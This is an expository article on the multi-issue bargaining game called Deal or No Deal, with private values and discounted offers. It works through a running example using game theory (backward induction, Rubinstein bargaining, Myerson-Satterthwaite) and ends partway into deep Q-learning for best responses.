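# Learning to Bargain over Several Items with Private Values and Discounted Offers

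## What is the bargaining game, and what does each player know?

In multi-issue bargaining, two parties negotiate over several things at once and must settle all of them in a single agreement. Because they may care about different things, a good agreement can leave both better off than meeting halfway on each one. In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues describe multi-issue bargaining as a de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation in both the social sciences and computing.

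Researchers who build negotiating programs mostly use one compact version of the game, often called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls that both can see. Each knows what the items are worth to them but not what they are worth to the other player. The players take turns making offers until one accepts or the turns run out, and in several versions a late deal is worth less than an early one. The game is hard to play well, but its rules are short and every game ends with a score, which makes it easy to judge a program's negotiating.

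### The rules

The game starts by randomly drawing a pool of items, with some number of units of each type, and a private valuation for each player. A valuation lists what one book, one hat and one ball are worth to that player, usually in whole numbers. Player 1 proposes a split of the entire pool. Player 2 either accepts it or proposes a different split, player 1 does the same in return, and so on. Only the latest offer can be accepted. Every item must go to one of the players, so an offer only needs to state one player's share.

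When a player accepts an offer, each player's payoff is the sum of their own per-unit values over the items they receive. If nobody accepts before the deadline, both get 0. In the usual ten-turn game, player 1 moves on odd turns and player 2 on even turns. On turn 10, player 2 can effectively only accept or let the game end without a deal, because player 1 has no turn left to answer a new offer.

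The valuations are random, but not completely so. Write $p_i$ for the number of units of type $i$ in the pool and $v_{j,i}$ for player $j$'s value for one unit of it. The standard game accepts a pair of valuations only if

- the whole pool is worth 10 to each player: $\sum_i p_i v_{1,i} = \sum_i p_i v_{2,i} = 10$;
- every item type is worth something to someone: $v_{1,i} + v_{2,i} > 0$ for every $i$;
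- some item type is worth something to both: $v_{1,i}\,v_{2,i} > 0$ for at least one $i$.

The fixed total puts both players on the same ten-point scale. The overlap condition ensures that both value at least one type of item, so no split can give both players 10. Without it, one player might value only the book and the other only the hats and balls, and both could score 10. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced these constraints to keep the negotiation competitive.

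Here is an instance. The pool holds 1 book, 2 hats and 3 balls. Player 1's values are (1, 3, 1), in the order book, hat, ball, and player 2's are (2, 1, 2). Both total 10: for player 1 that is 1 + 6 + 3, and for player 2 it is 2 + 2 + 6. The book can go to either player, the hats can divide in three ways and the balls in four, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible splits. As it happens, each player values a book exactly as much as a ball, so the payoffs depend only on how many hats player 1 gets and how many of the four other items. All 24 splits fit into fifteen cells, with player 1's payoff written first:

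| Player 1 gets | no other items | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | all 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hats | 6, 8 | 7, 6 | 8, 4 | 9, 2 | 10, 0 |
| one hat | 3, 9 | 4, 7 | 5, 5 | 6, 3 | 7, 1 |
| no hats | 0, 10 | 1, 8 | 2, 6 | 3, 4 | 4, 2 |

In the top left cell, player 1 takes both hats, player 2 takes the book and all the balls, and they score 6 and 8. No other split has a higher sum (14) or a higher product (48). The split with equal scores, in the middle of the table, gives each player 5, which is worse for both.

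### What player 1 cannot see

Neither player has the table, which would make the hats deal easy to find. Player 1 knows the pool, their own values and the rule that player 2's values also total 10. So player 2's values $(a, b, c)$ must be non-negative whole numbers with $a + 2b + 3c = 10$, which has 14 solutions. The list below groups them by the value of a hat, because that value determines how player 2 would feel about the hats deal.

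| Player 2's value for a hat | Possible valuations (book, hat, ball) | Player 2's payoff if player 1 keeps both hats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0, 0), (7, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2), (1, 0, 3) | 10 |
| 1 | (8, 1, 0), (5, 1, 1), (2, 1, 2) | 8 |
| 2 | (6, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1), (0, 2, 2) | 6 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 0), (1, 3, 1) | 4 |
| 4 | (2, 4, 0) | 2 |
| 5 | (0, 5, 0) | 0 |

Player 1 doesn't know player 2's values, so the same proposal could be worth all 10 points to player 2 or none. Player 1 also doesn't know whether their interests are directly opposed. If player 2's values are (1, 3, 1), the same as player 1's, their scores add up to 10 in every split, so one player can gain only what the other loses. If player 2's values are (10, 0, 0), player 2 wants only the book, so player 1 can give it up and still get 9 points while player 2 gets 10.

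Player 2 has the same problem, with 14 candidates for player 1's values. In other instances a player starts out knowing more. A player who values only the book, at 10, can infer from the constraints that the other player values all three types, which leaves four possibilities: (5, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 2). Beyond this, a player learns about the other's values only from the offers the other makes and refuses, and the other may have reasons to make misleading offers.

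### Where the game came from, and its versions

The game descends directly from a role-play exercise in DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015), *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*. In it, 89 pairs of people sat across a table and divided one painting, two lamps and three records from a storage locker, the same pool as above, with the same 24 splits. Each person had a private table of payoffs. In one condition the two sides had nearly identical preferences. In the other, one side prized the records and the other the lamps, so a trade would please both. Points became lottery tickets for a $100 prize. If a pair failed to agree within fifteen minutes, each person still got as many tickets as one of their favourite items would have earned. DeVault and colleagues used the bargaining to study the rhythm of conversation, which they wanted an animated character to reproduce.

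Lewis and colleagues adapted the exercise so that a computer could generate it in bulk. They changed the items to books, hats and balls, drew pools of 5 to 7 items, randomised the values under the three constraints, and allowed players to give up with 0 points each after ten turns. Their players negotiated in typed English. Most later work on learned strategies drops the conversation and keeps only formal offers, and researchers now share this version. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source library of games for machine learning, has it under the name "Bargaining", and the library's catalogue, *Available games*, credits both papers. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language-model agents by having them play each other, includes the game among its ten.

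The main versions of the game used to study learned strategies differ in how much they penalize delay. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) uses the basic game, with ten turns and no penalty for delay. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) adds a discount factor, γ = 0.9, so a deal at time $t$ gives each player the value of their items multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses the same formula with γ = 0.99, so delay reduces payoffs much less, and a coin toss decides who moves first.

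*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) gives each player a private outside offer, a bundle of items that the player receives if the talks fail. This is much like DeVault's consolation tickets, except that the other side does not know the bundle's value. On any turn, a player can also walk away and collect the outside offer, or reveal a rough signal of whether its value is high or low. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) reuses this version.

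| Version | Discount on a deal | Deadline | If there is no deal | Hats deal at the last possible moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | none | 10 turns, 5 each | 0 | 6 and 8 |
| Wang and Wellman | $0.9^t$ | 10 rounds of offers | 0 | 2.09 and 2.79 |
| Nguyen and Wellman | $0.99^t$ | 10 turns | 0 | 5.43 and 7.24 |
| Konicki and colleagues | $0.99^{\text{round}-1}$ | 5 rounds, both players moving in each | outside offer, times $0.99^{\text{round}}$ | 5.76 and 7.68 |

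The last column shows how different these games are to play. At γ = 0.9, the hats deal is worth 5.4 to player 1 and 7.2 to player 2 at $t = 1$, about 4.37 and 5.83 at $t = 3$, and roughly a third of its face value by $t = 10$. Suppose player 1 could take the hats at $t = 1$ or wait until $t = 3$ and get a ball as well. At γ = 0.9, waiting lowers player 1's payoff from 5.4 to 7 × 0.729 = 5.10. At γ = 0.99, two rounds of discounting have little effect, and waiting raises the payoff from 5.94 to 6.79. The versions also differ in when discounting starts, since $\gamma^t$ slightly discounts even a deal at $t = 1$, whereas Konicki and colleagues do not discount first-round deals.

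Nguyen and Wellman also draw the values by a different rule. Each value is a real number of at least 1, and each player's three per-unit values add up to something between 5 and 10. The instance above is allowed under that rule too, since 1 + 3 + 1 and 2 + 1 + 2 both equal 5. But the whole pool no longer has to be worth 10, so player 1 faces a continuum of possible opponents instead of 14. Results from the different versions are therefore not exactly comparable, even where the game has the same name.

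### How large the game is

An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. For player 1 at turn 3, it consists of the pool, the values (1, 3, 1), the offer player 1 made at turn 1 and the counteroffer player 2 made at turn 2. It does not include player 2's values. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that assigns a move, or a probability for each legal move, to every information state the player could be in. "Ask for both hats at turn 1" is one part of a policy for player 1. A complete policy also specifies what to do after each possible counteroffer, and covers every turn for every other pool and valuation.

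Li and colleagues estimated the number of information states in the undiscounted ten-turn game. They found 142 different valuations per player in the public set of 6,796 instances from the 2017 work, then simulated 10,000 games of random play and counted about 23.5 legal moves per turn. Player 1's last decision, at turn 9, comes after eight moves, so it has about $142 \times 23.5^8$ information states. Adding the earlier decisions barely changes player 1's total, which is about $1.32 \times 10^{13}$. For player 2 they give between $5 \times 10^{11}$ and $6 \times 10^{11}$, but their sum stops at the decision after seven moves. Player 2 also moves at turn 10, after nine moves, and by the same arithmetic that turn alone would add some $3 \times 10^{14}$.

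Even the single instance above is too large to write out. With the pool and player 1's values fixed, there are $24^8$, or about 110 billion, possible sequences of eight offers from a menu of 24.

### Best responses, regret and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given policy of the opponent. In this game, it also depends on what the player cannot see. Suppose player 2 accepts any offer worth at least 6 points to it at turn 2, and otherwise demands the whole pool from then on and accepts nothing. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that all 14 valuations are equally likely, as they are when the draw is uniform over the permitted pairs, which is the case for Konicki and colleagues. Player 1, holding (1, 3, 1), then has only one chance to make a deal that earns it any points.

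Asking for both hats yields 6 points and works against the 10 of 14 valuations in which a hat is worth 2 or less, so its expected payoff is 6 × 10/14, or 4.29. Asking for both hats and a ball yields 7 but works against only 8 valuations, for an expected payoff of 4.00. Asking for one hat and one ball works against 13, for an expected payoff of 3.71. No other offer has a higher expected payoff than 4.29, so a best response opens by asking for both hats. If player 1 knew that player 2's values were (2, 1, 2), the best opening would be to ask for both hats and a ball, which would yield a certain 7, one point more than player 1 gets without knowing those values.

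Regret measures how far a policy falls short of a best response. The player who opens with one hat and one ball has a regret of about 0.57 points (4.29 − 3.71) against this opponent. For a pair of policies, Wang and Wellman add the two players' regrets, each computed with the other's policy held fixed.

Suppose player 1 now asks for both hats at every turn and refuses anything else. That is still a best response, so player 1's regret is 0. But player 2 turns down 4 points under two of the 14 valuations and 2 points under one, and ends up with nothing in each case. Averaged over the 14, with player 1's values held at (1, 3, 1), player 2's regret is 10/14, about 0.71. Player 2 can remove this regret by accepting, at turn 2, any offer worth more than nothing. Player 1 should then ask for everything except the book, which is worth 9 points and fails under only two valuations, for an expected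 7.71. Asking for both hats now gives an expected 5.57, so player 1's regret rises to 2.14.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies for which both players' regrets are 0, meaning neither player can gain by switching policies alone. For example, it is an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole pool at every turn and never accept an offer. Neither can do better alone, because the opponent's offers are worth 0 and the opponent refuses every offer. This holds for every pool and every pair of valuations, as long as failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both players. Two policies can therefore have zero regret even though both players always get nothing.

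So researchers also score the outcome itself. Social welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, is 14 for the hats deal, 10 for the equal split and 0 for the mutual refusal. It ignores how the total is divided, so payoffs of 10 and 0 score the same as 5 and 5. The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without a deal, so it is 0 if either player gains nothing. Here both players get 0 without a deal, so the product is 48 for the hats deal and 25 for the equal split. The outcome that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. This solution is always Pareto-optimal, so no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

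In the basic game, the hats deal has both the highest social welfare and the highest Nash product. With outside offers, different deals can rank first on the two measures. Suppose player 1 has an outside offer worth 5 and player 2 has one worth 2, with no discount. The hats deal still has the highest sum of payoffs, but player 1 now gains only 1 point from it and player 2 gains 6, for a product of 6. If player 1 also gets a ball, the payoffs are 7 and 6, the gains are 2 and 4, and the product is 8, the highest of any split. The Nash bargaining solution therefore gives an extra ball to player 1, who has the better outside offer, which lowers social welfare by one point.

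## What does game theory predict when offers are discounted and values are private?

Suppose for now that both players can see both valuations. Even then, Nash equilibrium alone predicts very little, because it allows an outcome where both players demand the whole pool and never accept anything. That outcome depends on a threat no sensible player would carry out. If player 2 offered a hat on the last turn, player 1 would have to turn down 3 points and get 0.

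Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point on, and a pair of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. When values are known and there is a deadline, backward induction finds these equilibria by solving the last turn, using the answer to solve the turn before it, and continuing back to the first offer.

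### Reasoning back from the last offer

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2006), Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings apply this method to bargaining over several issues and credit it to Ståhl (1972). The responder accepts any offer worth at least as much as refusing. The proposer makes the offer it values most among those the responder would accept.

In the running instance with γ = 0.9 and ten offers, player 2 makes the tenth offer, and player 1 can still accept it. The payoffs below are undiscounted, with player 1's listed first.

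- Turn 10: player 2 asks for everything. Player 1 gets 0 either way and, by the rule above, accepts. The result is 0 and 10.
- Turn 9: player 2 can wait one turn for 10 points, which are worth 9 now, so player 1 must leave player 2 at least 9. The best player 1 can do is keep one hat, for 3 and 9.
- Turn 8: player 1 can wait for 3 points, worth 2.7 now. The cheapest way for player 2 to match that is to give up one hat, so the result is again 3 and 9.
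- Turn 7: player 2 can wait for 9 points, worth 8.1 now. The hats deal would give player 2 only 8, so player 1 again keeps one hat.

The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1, when player 1 asks for one hat and player 2 accepts. Player 1 scores 3 and player 2 scores 9.

With γ = 0.85, the predictions for the last three turns stay the same, but the prediction for turn 7 changes. The 9 points player 2 could get on the next turn are now worth only 7.65, so player 2 does better by accepting a deal in which player 1 keeps both hats, which gives 6 points to player 1 and 8 to player 2. On turn 6, player 1 can wait for those 6 points, which are then worth 5.1, and player 2's best offer is the same deal. This deal remains the prediction for every earlier turn, back to turn 1.

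The outcome switches at γ = 8/9 (about 0.889), where 9γ = 8. Above that value, player 2 would rather wait for 9 than take 8. No split gives player 2 anything between 8 and 9, so player 1 has to give up a whole hat.

The jump would disappear if the players could divide the items, which is the case Fatima and colleagues solve. In their solution, the proposer starts with the whole pool and first gives away the items on which it loses the fewest points per point the other side gains. Player 1 therefore gives away the book and the balls first, losing half a point per point given, and then the hats, losing 3. At γ = 0.9, player 1 could keep 1.81 hats on turn 7 instead of one. Working back to turn 1 gives a first offer worth about 6.36 and 7.29. At γ = 0.85, the offer is worth about 6.54 and 6.93. When the items are indivisible, the same change in γ moves the values from 3 and 9 to 6 and 8.

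Ties also matter because the items can't be divided. At γ = 0.9, player 2 is indifferent on turn 9, because 0.9 × 10 is exactly 9. If player 2 refused whenever indifferent, player 1 would end up with nothing. When γ is above 0.9, player 2 refuses any offer on turn 9 that leaves player 1 a hat, so player 1 gets 0 from start to finish. But this assumes that player 1 accepts an offer of nothing on turn 10. Player 1 loses nothing by refusing, and if player 2 expected a refusal, player 2 would have to give up a hat. The prediction would then be 3 for player 1 and 9 for player 2 for every γ between 8/9 and 1. With a divisible good, the proposer can break a tie by adding a tiny amount to the offer, but here the smallest addition lowers player 2's payoff by a full point.

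### Who makes the last offer

The rules determine who makes the last offer that the other player can accept. In the ten-turn game where accepting uses up a turn, player 1 makes it on turn 9 and would ask for the whole pool. At γ = 0.9, those 10 points are worth 9 to player 1 on turn 8, so player 2 must offer player 1 at least 9 points then and can keep only one ball or the book. Reasoning back to turn 1 doesn't improve player 2's share, so the first offer gives 9 points to player 1 and 2 to player 2.

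| γ | Player 2 makes the last offer (turn 10) | Player 1 makes the last offer (turn 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| 0.90 | 3, 9 | 9, 2 |
| 0.88 | 6, 8 | 8, 4 |
| 0.87 | 6, 8 | 7, 6 |
| 0.85 | 6, 8 | 6, 8 |

At γ = 0.99 the last proposer takes everything, or nearly everything if the other player refuses offers worth nothing. At γ = 0.85 the outcome doesn't depend on who proposes last. Each time backward induction reaches one of player 2's turns, player 1 accepts one point less, from 10 to 9, then 8, 7 and 6, because waiting would lose player 1 more than that. Player 1's share stops falling at 6 because the next split in player 2's favour would give player 1 three points less.

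Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the deadline. Two players divide one divisible pie, taking turns to make offers for as long as they like, and there is exactly one subgame perfect division. With a shared discount factor it is easy to derive. Every turn looks the same to whoever is proposing, so let the proposer's share be $x$. The responder could refuse and become the proposer, which is worth $\gamma x$ now, so the proposer must offer exactly that. Then $x + \gamma x = 1$, and the proposer gets

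$$x = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

When both players discount at γ = 0.9, the first proposer gets a share of about 0.53 and the responder gets 0.47. If they discount at different rates, the first proposer gets $(1-\gamma_2)/(1-\gamma_1\gamma_2)$, so a more patient player gets a larger share.

A deadline changes the first proposer's share a great deal. For the same pie and $n$ offers, the formula of Fatima and colleagues gives the first proposer $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots$, with $n$ terms. At γ = 0.9, that share is 0.34 with ten offers and 0.73 with nine. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.05 with ten and 0.96 with nine. The shares approach Rubinstein's only when there are enough turns for discounting to shrink the last proposer's advantage, and ten turns at γ = 0.99 are far too few.

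### What private values change

Backward induction worked because each player could calculate the least the other would accept, which they can't do when values are private. Suppose again that it is turn 9, γ = 0.9, and player 2 makes the last offer. Suppose also that player 1 has learned nothing from the earlier offers, so all 14 possible valuations for player 2 are equally likely. Whatever the valuation, player 2 can refuse and take the whole pool on turn 10, which is worth 9 now. So player 2 accepts only if the items player 1 requests are worth at most 1 point to player 2.

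Asking for one hat meets that condition under seven valuations, so the expected payoff is 3 × 7/14 = 1.5. Asking for both hats meets it only under the four valuations in which a hat is worth nothing to player 2, but the expected payoff is 6 × 4/14 = 1.71, and no other request does better. Player 1 therefore asks for both hats. The actual player 2, with values (2, 1, 2), refuses and takes everything a turn later. If player 1 had known those values, they would have asked for one hat and got 3 points. Player 2 gets the equivalent of 9 points in both cases, so the players' combined payoff is 3 points lower when player 1 doesn't know the values.

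Player 1 can learn from the refusal because waiting reduces payoffs. A player 2 who places no value on hats would lose a tenth of their payoff by refusing, while any other player 2 would lose at least 2 points by accepting. After a refusal, player 1 can therefore rule out the four valuations in which hats are worth nothing. If turns remained, player 1 could ask for less. But a player 2 who expected that might refuse an offer they would otherwise have accepted, and player 1 would then learn less from a refusal.

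Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analysed a bargaining game with two players and two periods. They solved it using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs about the other, and the beliefs follow Bayes's rule wherever it applies. They found, counterintuitively, that a player can benefit from having a higher cost of delay. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, reports that result and studies a longer game in which both sides are uncertain. In that game, the players reveal their information gradually, at a rate that depends on their costs of delay.

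Players also have reasons to disguise their values. In *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms*, Pęski (2019) has Alice and Bob divide a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry. Say Bob values the chocolate at 0.6 and the strawberry at 0.4, and Alice values them the other way round. If both know this and are very patient, each takes their favourite part and gets 0.6. If Bob instead believes that Alice's values are almost the same as his, he thinks the strawberry is worth only about 0.4 to her and adds a sixth of the chocolate to bring her up to half. Alice's true payoff rises to about 0.67 and Bob's falls to 0.5. She does best when Bob thinks her tastes are as close to his as possible.

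### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

For the sale of a single object, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private values make some loss unavoidable. A seller owns one indivisible object, which a buyer might purchase for money. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent draws from two intervals, with positive probability density throughout each interval, and the interiors of the intervals overlap. Both people are risk neutral. Then, without an outside subsidy, no procedure for settling the trade can have all three of these properties:

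- incentive compatibility: each person does best by reporting their true value if the other does;
- individual rationality: each person, knowing their own value, expects not to lose by taking part;
- ex post efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

The result covers haggling as well as formal procedures because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both people for their values and then carry out the moves they would have made in that equilibrium. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so it would not have been an equilibrium. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in a survey also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, note that the theorem extends to bargaining over time if both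 sides discount at the same rate, with delay in trade taking the place of uncertainty about whether trade happens.

If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure makes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. It captures 84% of the potential gains. Capturing all of them would require an outsider to contribute at least 1/6.

The bargaining game does not meet several conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. It has several items, neither player owns them at the start, and no money changes hands. The players' values are not independent, because the rules for drawing them exclude some pairs. In the standard version the values are whole numbers, so they do not have the probability densities the theorem assumes. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why this matters with an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's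 is 0 or 3, with all four pairs equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others.

The most important difference between the theorem and the basic bargaining game is what the players are unsure about. In the theorem, they can't be certain that any trade is worthwhile. If they were, a single price between the two ranges of values would always work, as Ausubel and colleagues point out. In the basic bargaining game, both players know that no split can leave anyone worse off than the 0 points they would get without a deal, but they don't know which split is best. Private outside offers, as in the version Konicki and colleagues use, bring back the doubt about whether any deal is worthwhile, because a player may then prefer to have no deal.

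So the theorem doesn't show that players of the basic game must waste value, but honest reporting is still hard to get. A mediator could ask both players for their values and give each type of item to whoever claims the higher one, with a coin toss for ties. If both are honest in the running instance, this produces the hats deal. But if player 1 reports honestly and all 14 of player 1's possible valuations are equally likely, player 2, whose true values are (2, 1, 2), expects 6.43 points from honesty and 6.50 from claiming (1, 0, 3), which overstates the balls. Against the actual player 1, that claim creates a tie for the book, and half the time the coin toss replaces the hats deal with a split worth 7 and 6. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, argue that people bargaining over several things with private preferences may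 do best to accept some inefficiency of this sort.

### Trading across items

When the players disagree about the relative value of the items, both can gain from a trade. In the split worth 5 points to each player, player 1 has one hat and two balls. Trading both balls for the second hat leads to the hats deal, in which player 1 loses 2 points and gains 3, while player 2 loses 1 and gains 4. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, retell a story from a 1925 lecture by Mary Parker Follett, an early writer on management, in which two sisters cut an orange in half and later discover that one wanted only the peel and the other only the juice.

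Players can make such trades only if they negotiate over the items together. Fatima and colleagues give an example with three divisible issues, known values, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. The first mover gets 3.75 if the players settle the third issue separately from the other two, and 5.125 if they settle all three together. The other player gets 0.875 either way.

Private values sharpen this difference. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) gives an example in which Alice might sell Bob some of her four rugs. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to him. Each of the four pairings of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows which rug has which pairing. They therefore know that the right trades would gain 14 in total, but not which rugs should change hands.

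If they haggle over each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient. Efficiency would require Alice to offer each of the two rugs she doesn't want for 2 or less, but she would rather hold out for more in case Bob values one of them at 10. If an offer can instead put a price on every bundle, every equilibrium is efficient. Alice can name one price for any group of three rugs that includes the two she doesn't want, and let Bob choose the third. She knows that the right group is worth 8 to her and 22 to him, so she doesn't need to find out his value for each rug.

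The published version, *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025), adds laboratory experiments in which people also reached efficient trades when the rules allowed rich enough offers. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports similar laboratory results. Bargainers often traded the efficient set of issues despite knowing little about each one, but this depended on being able to make deals on bundles. More information raised agreement rates when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks.

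Deal or No Deal only partly meets the conditions for these results. Every offer covers the whole pool, so players can always trade across items. But they have no money with which to divide the gains, and they don't know how large the gains are, since that depends on how much their values differ. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, points out that money is central to most real negotiations over several things, such as mergers and labour contracts.

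### Many equilibria and no exact solution

Pęski's model is closer to this game. Alice and Bob make alternating offers over a pie with different parts, no money changes hands, and Alice's relative values are private. Offers can be much richer than a single split. For instance, Bob can offer Alice a menu of splits to choose from. In the running instance, player 1 might let player 2 choose between a split where player 1 keeps both hats and nothing else, worth 6 to player 1, and one where player 1 keeps one hat and everything else, worth 7. A player 2 who values only hats would pick the second and get 5 points, compared with 0 from the plain hats deal.

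Pęski shows that with such offers and a pie of two parts, Bob's equilibrium payoff approaches a single value as the delay between turns shrinks, and for almost all beliefs Alice's does too. The result fails with more than two parts. If the players can offer only plain splits, there may be many equilibria, including one in which Alice always gets the worst payoff that any belief of Bob's could give her. Deal or No Deal has three types of item, only plain splits, and private values for both players.

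The extra equilibria come from beliefs about moves that nobody expects. Suppose that in some equilibrium player 1 opens with the same request whatever their values. If player 1 opens differently, Bayes's rule doesn't determine what player 2 should believe, because that opening had probability zero. Player 2 may then conclude that player 1 wants only the book, expect to keep the hats and balls for 8 points, and refuse anything less. If player 1 expects that reaction, they will make the usual request. A different belief about the same surprise would support a different equilibrium. Jackson and colleagues find the same problem even with bundled offers. When the total gain is known exactly, every equilibrium is efficient, but slight uncertainty about it adds many other equilibria that depend on extreme changes of belief. They restore the original result by assuming that players occasionally make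 small mistakes, so that no move is completely unexpected.

Private values also make the game harder to solve. With known values, earlier offers don't affect what remains, so we can solve the game backward from the last turn in ten steps, each comparing 24 splits. With private values, we can't solve the last turn on its own. Player 1's best move on turn 9 depends on what the earlier offers revealed. What they revealed depends on how player 2 would have played under each possible valuation, and that depends on what player 2 expected to happen on turn 9.

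A computer would have to solve for the strategies and beliefs together at every information state. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates on the order of $10^{11}$ information states for each player in a ten-round game, which is too many to enumerate even though it is lower than Li and colleagues' figure for player 1. In that paper's version of the game, chance can also end the talks in any round with probability ε, so a payoff one round away is worth γ(1 − ε) of its face value.

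The problem becomes much easier if one player's strategy is fixed. Player 1's beliefs then follow from Bayes's rule, and finding the best reply is a decision problem for a single player. However, Li and colleagues note that calculating those beliefs exactly is generally intractable in a game this large.

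## How does an agent learn a good reply to a given opponent?

Long before researchers trained programs to negotiate, they wrote the strategies by hand. The usual kind is a concession rule, which sets how much the program demands at each moment. The program accepts any offer that meets the demand. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a standard form for a negotiation with deadline $T$:

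$$u(t) = P_{\min} + (P_{\max} - P_{\min})\left(1 - (t/T)^{1/c}\right)$$

The demand falls from $P_{\max}$ to $P_{\min}$, and the concession factor $c$ controls how fast. On a ten-point scale with ten turns, a program with $c = 0.2$ still demands 9.7 points at turn 5, while one with $c = 1$ demands 5 and one with $c = 5$ demands 1.3. Other rules copy the opponent. In one form of tit-for-tat, if the opponent raises its offer on some issue from 4 to 5, the program multiplies its own claim on that issue by 4/5.

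When the opponent's rule is known and there is only one pie, a player can find the best reply with calculus. Suppose the opponent's demand falls from the whole pie to nothing over $T$ turns. A player who waits until turn $t$ can get a share of $(t/T)^{1/c}$, which is worth $(t/T)^{1/c}\gamma^t$ after discounting. Chang shows that this value is highest at $t = -1/(c \ln \gamma)$, or at the deadline if that comes first. With 20 turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the player should settle around turn 9.5 if $c = 1$ and around turn 4.7 if $c = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the player should wait until the deadline for both values of $c$.

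In Deal or No Deal, the opponent's replies also depend on its hidden values, and the opponent may be a neural network whose rule nobody can write down. The agent can instead play against it many times and learn from the results.

### Why a fixed opponent makes learning easier

In reinforcement learning, a program tries moves, observes their payoffs, and shifts towards the moves with the highest payoffs. This is simplest when the same move in the same situation always has the same odds of each outcome, which a fixed opponent guarantees. For example, against the opponent from the first section, which accepts at turn 2 any offer worth at least 6 points to it, asking for both hats succeeds in 10 games out of 14. Player 1 doesn't need to know that these odds come from the opponent's values and threshold, and can treat the opponent as part of the environment, like the random draw of the pool.

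The odds stay the same only if the learner's description of the situation includes everything it has seen, and some agents' descriptions leave out part of it. Chang's networks take the opponent's latest offer and the time as input. The agents in *Reward-Based Negotiating Agent Strategies* (Higa, Fujita and colleagues, 2023) use the most recent offers from both sides and the time. If player 2 asks for the balls at turn 2 and the book at turn 8, the first request is no longer in such an agent's input at turn 9, although it was evidence about player 2's values.

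*NashDreamer* (2026), which studies two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, trains its best-response learner for 3,000 steps, a tenth of what the most heavily trained policy under test received. This gives a rough idea of how much training a fixed opponent saves. But a learned best response may fall short of the true one, which makes any regret estimate based on it too low, so *NashDreamer* reports the best of ten training runs. It also checks for failed searches. A best response should earn at least as much against the tested policy as that policy earns against itself. If the learner earns less, it has searched too little, and its result is no evidence that the policy is hard to beat.

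### Deep Q-learning for the bargaining game

Q-learning estimates the payoff $Q(s, a)$ that a player can expect after making legal move $a$ in information state $s$ and playing well from then on. The player then makes the move with the highest estimate. A table of these estimates would be far too large for this game, so a deep Q-network (DQN) computes them with a neural network, which can generalise from the states it was trained on to similar new ones.

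Konicki and colleagues encode an information state as a string of bits. Here is the result of applying their method to the pool of 1 book, 2 hats and 3 balls.

- The player's own values take four bits per item type, so (1, 3, 1) becomes 0001, 0011, 0001.
- One bit records whether the player's own outside offer is high or low.
- Each of the ten turns has nine bits for the split on offer. Two of them cover the possible numbers of books, three the hats and four the balls. A tenth bit records whether the player who moved revealed their signal.
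- Two bits hold the other player's signal: 00 if it is still hidden, 01 for low and 10 for high.
- The last bit switches to 1 when the negotiation is over.

That makes 12 + 1 + 100 + 2 + 1 = 116 bits. The network has one output for each move. A player can offer any of 24 splits, with or without revealing the signal, which gives 48 moves. Accepting and walking away bring the total to 50. Player 1 cannot accept or walk away on the first turn. In versions without signals or outside offers, 25 outputs are enough.

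No move earns anything until the game ends. The payoff then arrives in one piece, already discounted for the time the deal took. To learn from it, the network compares its estimate for a move with a target:

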